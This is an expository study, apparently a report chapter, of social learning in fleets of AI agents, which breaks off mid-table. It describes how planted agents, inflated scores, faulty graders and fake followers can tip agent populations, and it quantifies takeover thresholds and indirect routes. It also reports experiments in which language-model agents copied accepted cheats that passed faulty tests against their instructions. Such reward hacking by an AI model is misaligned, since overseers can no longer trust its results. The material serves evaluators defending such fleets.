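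Proportional copiers with floors recover after the planting stops because a straight line between two floors has a slope below one. Floors can also cancel out a moderate amount of majority copying. Suppose an agent follows its own habit some of the time and applies Boyd and Richerson's rule the rest of the time. Lock-in then requires *D* to be above 0.20 if the two floors are 0.045 each, as for the wiki's coined names, and above 0.78 if they are 0.14 each.

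### Nine language models and one hundred disputes

The May 2026 opinion experiment by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues provides such curves for nine language models. Its pairs of opinions included "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration", as well as a few harmless ones such as "cats" and "dogs". At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw the others' opinions in shuffled order, but not its own earlier answer. For almost every model and pair, the answers fitted one curve:

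*P* = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

*P* is the probability of choosing the first opinion. The balance *m* is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. The bias *h* is positive if the model leans towards the first opinion. The strength of majority copying is *β*, which is also the slope of the response curve at its steepest point when one plots it against the share of agents. The condition for lock-in is therefore that *β* exceeds one and the bias is smaller than

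*h*<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

This limit is 0.27 for *β* = 2 and 0.43 for *β* = 3. Within the limit, a population can remain at an opinion that its members lean against. More than 60% of the opinion pairs were within it for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the limit, De Marzo and colleagues took twenty random opinion pairs for each model and started populations with 95% of the agents holding the opinion the model leaned against. Populations within the limit tended to keep that opinion, and those outside it returned to the one the model favoured.

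The same curve predicts how many planted agents a takeover requires. Let *z* be the number of planted agents per regular agent, *M* the balance of opinion among all agents, and *s* the side the planted agents support, either 1 or −1. The population rests where

*M* = tanh[*β*(*M* + *h*)] + *z*(*s* − *M*)

As *z* grows, the stable state in which the original majority survives moves towards an unstable one, and the two merge and disappear when

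*z* = *β* sech²[*β*(*M* + *h*)] − 1

Solving both equations together gives the critical *z*. The table shows the results for 50 regular agents with *β* = 2. A bias of 0.1 is modest, since an agent with that bias picks its favoured side about 60% of the time when its peers are evenly split.

| Bias towards the current majority | Critical *z* | Planted agents needed | Share of all agents | Agents needed to reverse the takeover |
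|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.284 | 15 | 23% | 6 |
| 0 | 0.189 | 10 | 17% | 10 |
| −0.1 | 0.109 | 6 | 11% | 15 |

An exploiter who pushes the population towards an opinion that the model already slightly favours needs fewer than half as many planted agents as one who pushes the other way, and the takeover is much harder to undo. In all three cases, about four fifths of the regular agents still hold the original opinion just before the population tips. With no bias, raising *β* to 3 increases the critical number of planted agents from about 10 to about 16. However, the higher *β* also widens the range of biases for which a takeover can lock in.

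De Marzo and colleagues compared these predictions with experiments in which they gradually changed the number of planted agents on each side from 30 to none and back. The observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones. At each step, they allowed only 50 updates before measuring, an average of one per agent. Populations collapse slowly near the threshold, so such short steps could make them appear to tip later than they would with longer steps.

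Planted agents influence the others only through what the others see. An agent that posts three times as often as its peers can have the influence of three agents, so an evaluator should count visible entries as well as accounts. Fleet size may also matter, since in tests with 20 to 500 agents, majority copying was about as strong or stronger in larger groups, while bias tended to shrink. Rewording the prompt kept the shape of the curve but could move an opinion pair across the boundary.

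### Overturning an established convention

Researchers have also planted agents in groups that had agreed on a name for something. *The emergence of consensus* (Baronchelli, 2018) reports a theoretical threshold of about 10% for tipping the group in a simple naming game with two words, and a range of 10% to 40% when the planted agents vary in how committed they are.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with people. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's summary, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, ten groups of twenty people earned money for agreeing on a name. Once a group had settled on one, confederates pushed for another. They failed when they made up less than 25% of the group, but consistently overturned the convention when they reached the critical size. This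 threshold is well above the 11% that Boyd and Richerson's rule allows, which is consistent with people drawing on more than three past encounters.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with language models and found no single threshold for tipping a group. In each round, two random agents each chose one of two letters. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Most groups had 24 agents, and most agents could see their last five rounds. The researchers filled every agent's memory with past agreement on one letter, then added planted agents that always chose the other.

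In one population of 48 Llama 3 70B agents, a single planted agent (2%) was enough to tip the group. In a population of Llama 2 70B agents, it took 67%. Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned one of the letters without any planted agents. The result depended on which letter the group started with, because each model had a "strong" letter that was easy to introduce and hard to remove, and a "weak" one for which the opposite was true.

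Testing individual agents without any history would not have revealed which letter was strong. With the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent without memory chose M 51% of the time, too close to even for the researchers to detect a bias. The preference appeared only after a few rounds. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents without any history therefore misses some of the bias that determines the tipping share, so the evaluator also needs to test them with the kinds of histories they will have in use.

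Planted agents in these games win by making coordination fail. They never switch, so a regular agent loses points each time it meets one and has a reason to change. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) recorded every meeting in one such takeover. In a population of 24, six planted agents (a quarter) replaced the established convention within 162 interactions. This was a single run of one model, so it illustrates the process but does not establish a 25% threshold for language models.

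The share of planted agents needed to overturn a convention depends on which alternative they promote. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured this share for every pair of words in several sets of about eight, using four open-weight models. With a DeepSeek model, 3% of planted agents could move a population from one word for an emotion to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. Between some pairs, no number of planted agents could produce a stable switch.

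This lets an exploiter take an indirect route. Suppose that moving a population directly from convention A to convention B takes 40% planted agents, while moving it from A to C takes 15% and from C to B takes 20%. A group making up 20% of the population can then reach B in two stages. Flint and colleagues found such routes, including some to conventions that no direct attack could reach. But the two stages together required a smaller share than the direct attack in fewer than 10% of the possible routes with one stop. The calculation also assumes that agents stop considering the old convention after each stage, which a real exploiter could not count on. Still, an evaluator who tests only one rival option could greatly overestimate a fleet's resistance.

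The share of planted agents needed to tip a population can rise or fall as the population grows, and it settles at a fixed value only above a certain size. In small populations, the share also varies considerably between runs. A threshold measured with 24 agents may therefore not hold for a fleet of a thousand.

### Agents that choose in sequence

In the models so far, agents can change their minds. When each agent chooses only once, in sequence, a few early choices can decide all the later ones, however large the population is. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch gave a classic explanation of this process, called an **information cascade**, in 1992.

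Suppose that one of two tools is better, and that each agent runs a private test that identifies it correctly 60% of the time. Agents see all earlier choices but not the earlier test results. The first agent follows its test. If the second agent's test disagrees with the first agent's choice, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume the second agent follows its own test. But if the first two agents choose the same tool, the third should choose it too, even when its own test favours the other, because two tests outweigh one. The third agent's choice then reveals nothing about its test, so every later agent is in the same position and makes the same choice.

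The first two tests both favour the better tool 36% of the time and both favour the worse one 16% of the time. Otherwise they cancel out and the process starts over. A cascade therefore ends on the worse tool with probability 16/(16 + 36), or about 31%. If a hundred agents had pooled their test results instead, they would have chosen correctly about 98% of the time.

An exploiter whose planted agent chooses first can raise the chance of a cascade on the worse tool from 31% to 58%, provided the others believe that the first choice was honest. An exploiter who controls the first two turns is certain to succeed. In theory, a little new public evidence can reverse such a cascade, because agents that reason correctly know that the followers added no information. An agent that simply counts supporters will instead treat each follower as a separate piece of evidence.

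Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, studied how language models behave in such sequences. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in which people chose songs by unknown bands, and some could see how often others had downloaded each song. In the October 2026 version, agents with assigned ages, countries and musical tastes saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four songs, read their lyrics, and decided which to recommend.

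For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 populations, or "worlds". In one world, 1,440 agents chose without any information about the others. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the titles in random order. In the other eight, also of 720 agents each, agents saw the same counts, with the titles sorted by them. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

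Seeing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from those its agents made independently. The average shift, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, was about nine times as large as among the people in Music Lab when the songs were in random order, and four times as large when the list was sorted. Different worlds with the same model and songs also ended up with different hits.

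To see how much the early agents mattered, Hashemi and colleagues correlated each song's share of later recommendations with its share among the first 30 agents. They also correlated each song's share in the whole world with its share when agents chose independently. The table shows some of the results for sorted lists.

| Population | Correlation with independent choices | Correlation between first 30 and later agents |
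|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 0.998 |

Among Gemma 3 4B agents, the first 4% of the population determined almost exactly which songs the other 96% recommended, and the songs' independent appeal made little difference. For GPT-5, the early agents' choices and the songs' independent appeal correlated about equally with the later agents' recommendations, so the early agents may have predicted the later ones largely because both groups would have picked similar songs independently. The experiment had no planted agents, so it shows how strongly some fleets depend on their first members, but not how often an exploiter could make a chosen song win.

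People's choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 Music Lab worlds. The language models' choices did not do so consistently, and the average change under sorted lists was close to zero. The comparison is only approximate because people listened to and downloaded songs, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Letting agents read the lyrics of twelve songs instead of four reduced herding but did not remove it.

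More capable models herded less in this experiment. With sorted lists, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its shift away from independent choices was −0.85. De Marzo and colleagues found nearly the opposite: larger models generally followed the majority more strongly than smaller ones from the same family, though the difference was pronounced only for Qwen 2.5. Differences in setup may explain part of this. De Marzo and colleagues ran all their models with reasoning off or kept to a minimum. Their prompt contained little besides the majority's opinion, so a model that read it more carefully might follow the majority more closely. Hashemi and colleagues gave agents lyrics to judge, and five of their models reasoned before answering. Neither experiment separates the effects of size, reasoning and content, so they don't establish that upgrading a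 fleet's model makes it safer.

### When agents have evidence to weigh

Most of these tasks arguably give agents no reason to do anything but copy. In the opinion experiment, agents saw only two short labels and a list of who supported each. In the naming games, agents' only goal was to match their partners. Agents that can check an answer might behave differently.

The objection has little force for conventions, because many conventions in real fleets have no right answer either. Agents have to agree on file formats, message labels and the names of shared tasks, and an exploiter may benefit from choosing them. The tipping results from the naming games apply to these cases, but their exact thresholds do not. The herding experiment also partly answers the objection, because its agents followed the counts even though they could read the lyrics and apply their own tastes. The answer is only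 partial because musical taste has no right answer.

Agents also follow their peers on questions that have right answers, as in several experiments that Hashemi and colleagues review. Weng and colleagues (2025) found that all eleven models they tested conformed to their peers' answers, though larger models were more independent. Qu and colleagues (2026) found that models were easier to mislead than to correct, since wrong peers caused more harmful changes than right peers caused helpful ones. Wynn and colleagues (2025) observed accuracy falling in debates between agents when agents abandoned correct answers. These experiments show that evidence does not eliminate conformity, but in most of them the experimenters supply the peers' answers, so they do not show whether a whole population would lock in to one answer.

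Giving agents reasons of their own does not always help either. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, placed twenty agents in discussions of a policy, such as a return to the office, and gave sixteen of them specific reasons to oppose it. These sixteen stated their objections when asked privately beforehand, but in the group discussion 64% to 94% of them, depending on the model, said nothing against the policy. One agent then voiced its concerns and asked whether others shared them. For seven of the eight models, this greatly increased open opposition in at most 26% of the scenarios. The prompts had told the opposing agents that they wanted to fit in and that others seemed to support the policy. Without those statements, the rate of public conformity was still 52% to 92%. But the discussion lasted only two more rounds after the agent spoke up, and the study classified statements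 by counting keywords, so it is weak evidence about how long the silence would last.

The percentages from the opinion experiment are the results least likely to carry over to tasks with evidence. For one model, 60% of opinion pairs can lock in, but we can infer little from this about how often wrong answers to coding or security questions would lock in. The lock-in criterion still applies to these tasks because it depends only on the response curve, whatever produced it. To use it, the evaluator has to measure the curve with the evidence in the prompt, and with reasoning switched on if the fleet uses it.

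In the tanh curve, useful evidence acts as a bias towards the right answer, and it may also reduce *β* if agents pay less attention to their peers. To test whether the evidence is strong enough, one can show agents evenly split peers and measure how often they choose the right answer. At *β* = 2, a population cannot lock into the wrong answer if that rate is above 74%. At *β* = 3, the rate must be above 93%. The security monitors described earlier, which had an alert to judge, drifted back after the planted agents' pressure ended. Agents that follow the majority more strongly would need clearer evidence to do the same.

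## Copying the successful and what a false score buys

Majority copiers count how many of their peers use an option, so an exploiter influences them by adding supporters. Success copiers look at results, so a single agent with a high enough score can influence them, whether or not it earned that score.

### The pairwise rule

Many models of success copying use the same rule. An agent compares its payoff with that of one randomly chosen peer and adopts the peer's behaviour with probability

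1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × payoff gap))

The payoff gap is the peer's payoff minus the agent's own. The constant *β*, which is unrelated to the *β* of the previous section, sets how strongly this gap affects copying. At *β* = 0, the agent copies half the time whatever the payoffs are. When *β* is very high, it always copies a peer that did better and never copies one that did worse.

Suppose *β* is 1 and a behaviour's true payoff is 1 lower than that of the agent's current behaviour. An agent that sees the true payoffs copies it with probability 0.27. If the demonstrator adds 3 to its reported payoff, the behaviour appears better by 2 and the probability rises to 0.88. Overstating a payoff by *d* multiplies the odds of copying by exp(*βd*), which is about 20 here. An evaluator therefore has to estimate *β* in the units of the fleet's own scores. For language models, the rule is only an approximation.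 *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* applies it to simple programmed agents, while its language-model agents read about their peers' results and decide for themselves.

Success copying can harm a population even when every score is true, because an exploiter can earn a high score at others' expense and then be copied. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three language models write strategies for games in which individuals can gain at the group's expense. Some prompts asked for selfish strategies and others for strategies that served the group. The researchers then simulated 512 users who compared payoffs by the pairwise rule and copied one another's choice of model and prompt. In a game about contributing to a public good, populations that played in groups of four ended up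 65% of the way from the worst outcome to the best. In groups of 64, they reached only 4%, and 89% of users ended up with selfish prompts.

Willis and colleagues used *β* = 1 but scaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so even the largest possible payoff gap raised the probability of copying to only 73%. The same *β* would make a fleet far more responsive to score differences if its scores ran from 0 to 100.

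### Copying in proportion to the gap

Always copying a peer that did better can lead a population to the worse of two methods. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 10, a safe method always scores 4, while a risky one has a 45% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores 0, for an average of 4.5. When users of the two methods compare results, the safe user switches 45% of the time and the risky user 55%, so the population drifts towards the safe method even though its average score is lower.

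Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1998, looked for rules that avoid this. In his model, an agent sees one peer's action and latest payoff, remembers nothing from earlier rounds, and knows only the range within which payoffs fall. He asked which rules never lower the expected payoff, whatever the actions' true odds. All of them turned out to be rules of imitation, since switching to an action that nobody has demonstrated risks landing on the worst one. The best of them is **proportional imitation**: never copy a peer that did worse, and copy one that did better with probability equal to the payoff gap divided by the range of possible payoffs. (Proportional copying, by contrast, ignores payoffs altogether.)

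In the example, a safe user who sees a payoff of 10 now switches with probability 6/10, so safe users switch 45% × 0.6 = 27% of the time. Risky users switch 55% × 0.4 = 22% of the time. The difference of five percentage points equals the gap of 0.5 between the average payoffs, divided by the range of 10. This equality always holds because averaging is linear. An agent that responds to each observed gap in proportion to its size responds, on average, to the gap between the true means.

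Reversing the same example shows how an exploiter could spread a worse method through a fleet that always copies the better result. Suppose a careful method always scores 5.5, and a shortcut scores 6 nine times out of ten and zero the tenth time. The shortcut has a lower average but wins 90% of comparisons, so it spreads. Under proportional imitation, careful users switch in only 4.5% of comparisons and shortcut users in 5.5%, so the shortcut slowly disappears. The pairwise rule gives a similar result when *β* times the score gap is small, because the probability of switching is then nearly linear in the gap.

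Proportional imitation protects against noise but not against lies. It limits what a single lie can achieve, though, because Schlag's rule requires payoffs to have a known maximum. On the ten-point scale, an agent earning 5 has a 20% chance of copying a peer that reports 7 and a 50% chance of copying one that reports 10.

Ignoring peers' scores does not solve the problem. Schlag describes another rule that raises average payoffs just as quickly but uses only the agent's own payoff. The agent copies a peer with probability equal to the gap between its own payoff and the maximum possible payoff, divided by the payoff range. If payoffs run from 0 to 10, an agent earning 5 copies any peer with probability 50%, as if that peer had reported a 10, so a planted agent gains as much as it could by lying without having to lie.

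### False reports and faulty graders

An agent can look more successful than it is by misreporting its payoff, satisfying a faulty grader, or taking large risks and getting lucky. The first two both inflate the agent's score, but they have different effects on the agents that copy it.

After a false report, an agent that copies the behaviour gets the true, lower payoff. It reports that payoff honestly and often switches back. Suppose that planted agents make up a share *f* of everyone's peers, and that a share *y* of the honest agents use the worse behaviour from the earlier example. Honest agents using the better behaviour adopt the worse one with probability 0.88 after meeting a planted agent and 0.27 after meeting an honest user. Honest users of the worse behaviour return with probability 0.73 when they meet someone using the better one. The two flows balance when

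0.88*f* = (1 − *f*)(0.73 − 0.27)*y*

The table gives the resulting values of *y*, with other columns for smaller and larger lies.

| Planted share of peers | Payoff overstated by 1 | Overstated by 3 | Overstated without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 10% | 11% |
| 10% | 12% | 21% | 24% |
| 20% | 27% | 48% | 54% |
| 35% | 58% | 100% | 100% |

Beyond a certain size, larger lies add little because the probability of copying cannot exceed 1. An exploiter gains more by planting more liars. If the planted agents leave, honest agents return to the better behaviour, unless none of them still uses it for the others to copy.

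With a faulty grader, every agent that adopts the behaviour receives the inflated score, so others are likely to copy it too. If the behaviour's true payoff is 1 lower than the alternative's but the grader adds 3, the share *x* of agents using it grows by (0.88 − 0.12)*x*(1 − *x*) each round. Starting from one agent in a hundred, the behaviour spreads to more than half the fleet after eight rounds and eventually to every agent. The exploiter has to find the fault and demonstrate the behaviour once, but does not need to keep any planted agents in place.

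### Lucky winners

An agent can reach the top of a ranking by taking large risks, without a false report or a faulty grader. Suppose 100 agents are equally good and their scores vary randomly, following the same normal distribution. Each agent has a 0.6% chance of scoring more than 2.5 standard deviations above average, but the chance that at least one of them does is 46%. The expected top score is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and with 1,000 agents it rises to about 3.2. An agent that copies the winner's method can expect only an average score.

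Risk-taking makes this worse. If one of the 100 agents uses a method that is worse by one standard deviation on average but whose scores vary twice as much, it comes first about 4% of the time, compared with about 1% for each of the others. If ten of the 100 use such a method, one of them comes first about 36% of the time. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) traces this idea to a 1991 model by James March, in which a competitor's average quality matters less as the number of competitors grows, until only the spread of its results decides who wins.

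A higher score can even be evidence of a worse method. In the fleet with ten risk-takers, the risk-takers make up about 12% of the agents scoring two standard deviations above the ordinary average, but 88% of those scoring four above it. Denrell and Liu's 2012 model, which Liu and Tsay summarise, reaches a similar conclusion by adding feedback, such as a popular song gaining listeners because it is popular. When feedback strengthens early luck and differences in merit are small, the top performers may have less merit than those just below them. In an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US music charts from 1980 to 2008, acts whose single reached the top 20 averaged about 40th to 45th place with their next one. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted rank for their next single.

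Schlag (1999), in *Which One Should I Imitate?*, found that an agent who can see two others should sometimes copy the second most successful, though less often than the most successful. Many fleets of AI agents instead copy only the top entry on a leaderboard. An evaluator can find out how much of a winner's lead was luck by rerunning the winner's method on new tasks.

### When an imitator can't be exploited

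Success copying is nonetheless hard to exploit in a large class of games. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010; final version 2012) started from an experiment in which people played a market game against computer programs. On average, people easily beat every program except one, which copied the last move of whichever player had been more successful.

In the theorem, such an imitator repeats a symmetric game forever against an opponent that knows exactly what it will do and tries to get as far ahead as possible. The imitator switches to the opponent's last move only if that move earned strictly more than its own. Duersch and colleagues proved that, in games with finitely many moves, the opponent's total lead stays below a fixed limit unless the game contains a set of moves like rock-paper-scissors, in which every move loses to another move in the set.

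In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 points if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. Against an imitator that starts by swerving, the opponent can go straight and score 3 points more than the imitator. But the imitator then goes straight too, and the opponent can never get further ahead. The imitator copies any winning move, so the opponent can win again only with a move that beats the copied one. In most games, the opponent eventually runs out of such moves. But in rock-paper-scissors, the opponent can beat rock with paper, the copied paper with scissors, the copied scissors with rock, and so on forever.

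In any symmetric game with two moves, including the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent's total lead cannot exceed the largest lead possible in one round. The same limit holds for many games with more moves, such as those in which players contribute to a public good. For some other games, including a standard model of bargaining, Duersch and colleagues proved only that the lead is finite.

The theorem limits how far an exploiter can get ahead, but not how much it can change the imitator's behaviour. In the chicken example, a single round made the imitator go straight forever, after which both players earn nothing. That outcome is a success for an exploiter that wants to spread a behaviour and doesn't mind what it earns.

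The protection also weakens with more players. Duersch and colleagues give an example with three firms that sell the same product, two of them exploiters. In one round the imitator produces nothing, and the exploiters share the market and earn 1,012.50 each. The imitator then copies their output. In response, one exploiter floods the market, so every firm that produces loses money. The other exploiter produces nothing and breaks even, so the imitator copies it and leaves the market again. The exploiters take turns flooding the market, which costs 34 each time, and can exploit the imitator without limit. Checking scores would not stop them, because all the payoffs are real.

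Finally, the imitator must see true payoffs. In the chicken example, suppose the exploiter goes straight, earns 4 and reports 0. The imitator, which earned 1 by swerving, sees no reason to change. The exploiter can repeat this and gain 3 points on the imitator every round. If it reported its payoffs truthfully, then under the theorem, it could win only once. An imitator that knows the rules of the game and sees its opponent's moves could work out the true payoff, but one that relies on reported scores cannot.

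### Cheats that the grader accepts

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested a faulty grader on language-model agents in November 2026. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how work is graded. The study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, plus smaller tests of two open models. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

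Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to write code for particular test inputs or tamper with the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test by breaking these rules counted as cheating. In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check marked code accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise.

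When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams during the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when theirs omitted it.

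Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents wrote their own code, so they copied the idea rather than the text. Seeing a single accepted cheat produced most of the increase in cheating, as the table shows.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
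| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had noticed the problem and wasn't just failing to write a working cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A developer therefore can't infer how well a fleet of agents will resist copying cheats from which company made the model.

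The habit carried over to new tasks only in some conditions. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty.

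### Networks of 256 agents and the effect of warnings

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The submissions had no labels. In networks where the honest planted agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

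Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating reached 34% of agents when links were random and 26% when neighbours were also linked to one another, but the experiment was too small to show that the difference was real. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so the cheating did not carry over from the first.

Some agents in the networks cheated before any of their neighbours had. A further experiment suggests that one reason is seeing honest teammates fail. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, although they had no cheat to copy. No agents cheated in teams of the same size with an empty record.

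Warnings worked well when the record contained no endorsement of the cheat. When an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, warnings from the honest planted agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds.

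A warning was much less effective once the record marked the cheat as accepted. After the warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled. The warning's placement also mattered. A note in the record above an honest agent's code, explaining why that agent had stopped, made almost no difference (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it). A chat message from the cheater recommending its approach also made almost no difference, so an exploiter in this setting gains more from having the cheat marked as accepted than from arguing for it.

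### Success, permission or exposure

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because it succeeded, because they take its acceptance as permission, or just because they have seen a way to pass. These results for gpt-5.6-luna help distinguish between the explanations. They come from several experiments, so the differences between rows are approximate.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
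| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record, and the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no labels and no such sentence | 64% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, then a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |

Exposure alone accounts for much of the effect, since an unlabelled cheat raised cheating from 6% to 64%. Permission also matters, because the sentence about acceptance raised cheating to 44% even with no demonstrator to copy. Vaid favours permission as an explanation for the effect of labels, and notes that agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B also support this explanation, though only for a small model. On a scale from 0 (an agent working alone) to 1 (an agent told that it may cheat), the model's internal activity averaged 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after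 an unlabelled one.

The evidence for success copying is weaker. Agents also read in the note about the audit that the cheater had received a penalty. An agent that copied high payoffs should then have avoided the cheat, but 68% of agents copied it. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that were then shown one of these cheats, 59 (34%) cheated anyway. That rate is well above the rate for agents working alone, but below the 44% for agents that had only read the sentence about acceptance. How much of the cheating comes from seeing a rejected cheat therefore depends on which group is the right comparison.

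Agents copied cheats even when they were labeled "rejected", but this doesn't rule out success copying either. Agents could run the visible tests themselves and see that a cheat passed all of them while honest code failed one, whatever the label said. Telling agents that the test was faulty should make passing it less impressive. Doing so cut copying from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. These drops are hard to interpret, because the note could also have made cheating seem less acceptable.

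The labels combine payoff and permission, so they cannot show how much payoffs alone influence agents. An evaluator could separate the two by running the score-swapping test from the section on measurement on two approaches that both follow the rules. If agents mostly used methods they had seen, regardless of score, a rejected cheat would still help the exploiter for as long as it stayed in the shared record.

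## Copying the prestigious and how standing is faked

When learners can't see results, they can copy the prestigious instead. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) proposed a theory of how deference became a sign of skill in demonstrators. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) restates the theory as a sequence of evolutionary steps. Learners who could rank demonstrators by skill had an advantage. They then competed for access to the best demonstrators by offering them gifts, help and public praise. Newcomers could see who received these and so find skilled demonstrators without having to judge skill themselves. Henrich and Gil-White call this kind of status prestige and distinguish it from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it.

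In this account, deference is informative partly because people must give gifts and labour to those they defer to, so they have a reason to choose carefully. A download or a "like" takes almost no effort, so an exploiter can produce thousands for itself.

Even among people, prestige is not always linked to skill. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) reviews field studies that found links between respect and hunting ability in small-scale societies, and one that found no link between prestige and knowledge of plants.

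### Cues from the demonstrator and from its audience

In *Formalising prestige bias*, Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024) divide the signs of prestige into two kinds. First-order cues belong to the demonstrator, such as a job title, expensive clothes or a confident manner. Second-order cues come from other learners, such as how many of them watch or copy the demonstrator. An exploiter can fake a title just by changing how it presents itself, but to fake an audience it has to make others appear to follow it.

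Nakata and colleagues simulated both kinds with 100 agents, each using one of two equally good behaviours. In every round, each agent picks a demonstrator, adopts its behaviour, and occasionally switches at random. The probability of picking demonstrator *k* depends on its standing *v*<sub>k</sub>:

*q*<sub>k</sub> = *v*<sub>k</sub><sup>*ξ*</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub><sup>*ξ*</sup>

The constant *ξ* sets the strength of prestige copying, and at *ξ* = 0 agents ignore standing. In the first-order version, ten agents always have a standing of 10 and the other ninety have a standing of 1. At *ξ* = 1, those ten receive 53% of all choices. In the second-order version, all agents start with equal standing, and an agent's standing is the number of times others have chosen it.

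When agents rarely switched at random, one behaviour soon dominated under both first-order and second-order cues. With a 1% chance of switching per round, neither behaviour dominated for long under first-order cues, because ten agents shared the influence equally. Under second-order cues, one behaviour still dominated until the other abruptly replaced it. At *ξ* = 1, more than 80% of the population sometimes changed behaviour in a single round, because attention had concentrated on so few agents that a random switch by one of them could lead almost everyone else to switch.

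Nakata and colleagues attribute the difference to how unequal standing was, not to its changing over time. A fleet with a few fixed, very prominent agents could therefore be just as unstable. An exploiter could compromise one such agent instead of planting the large minority needed to tip agents that copy the majority.

### How attention feeds on itself

Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, model how attention becomes so concentrated. Learners choose demonstrators one after another, and each demonstrator's chance is proportional to

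*α* × success score + (1 − *α*) × number of learners who have already chosen it

where *α* is the weight on success. If all learners use the same weight and judge success in the same way, this is equivalent to a Pólya urn, a classic model in which one draws a coloured ball and puts it back together with another of the same colour. Each draw makes that colour more likely to come up again.

Suppose there are 100 equally good demonstrators, each with a success score of 1, and learners give equal weight to success and followers. The first learner picks at random, which doubles the chosen demonstrator's weight. After very many learners, the most popular demonstrator has attracted about 5% of them on average, five times an equal share, although it is no better than the rest. Success copying resembles natural selection, but Egozi and Ram compare prestige copying to genetic drift, which changes populations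 by chance. Prestige copying also speeds up the change.

An exploiter can replace chance with fake followers. In a Pólya urn, the expected share of future draws equals the current share of balls. If one of the 100 demonstrators starts with *k* fake followers, its expected share of the real learners is therefore

(*r* + *k*) / (100*r* + *k*), where *r* = *α*/(1 − *α*)

| Weight on success | No fake followers | 10 fake followers | 100 fake followers |
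|---|---|---|---|
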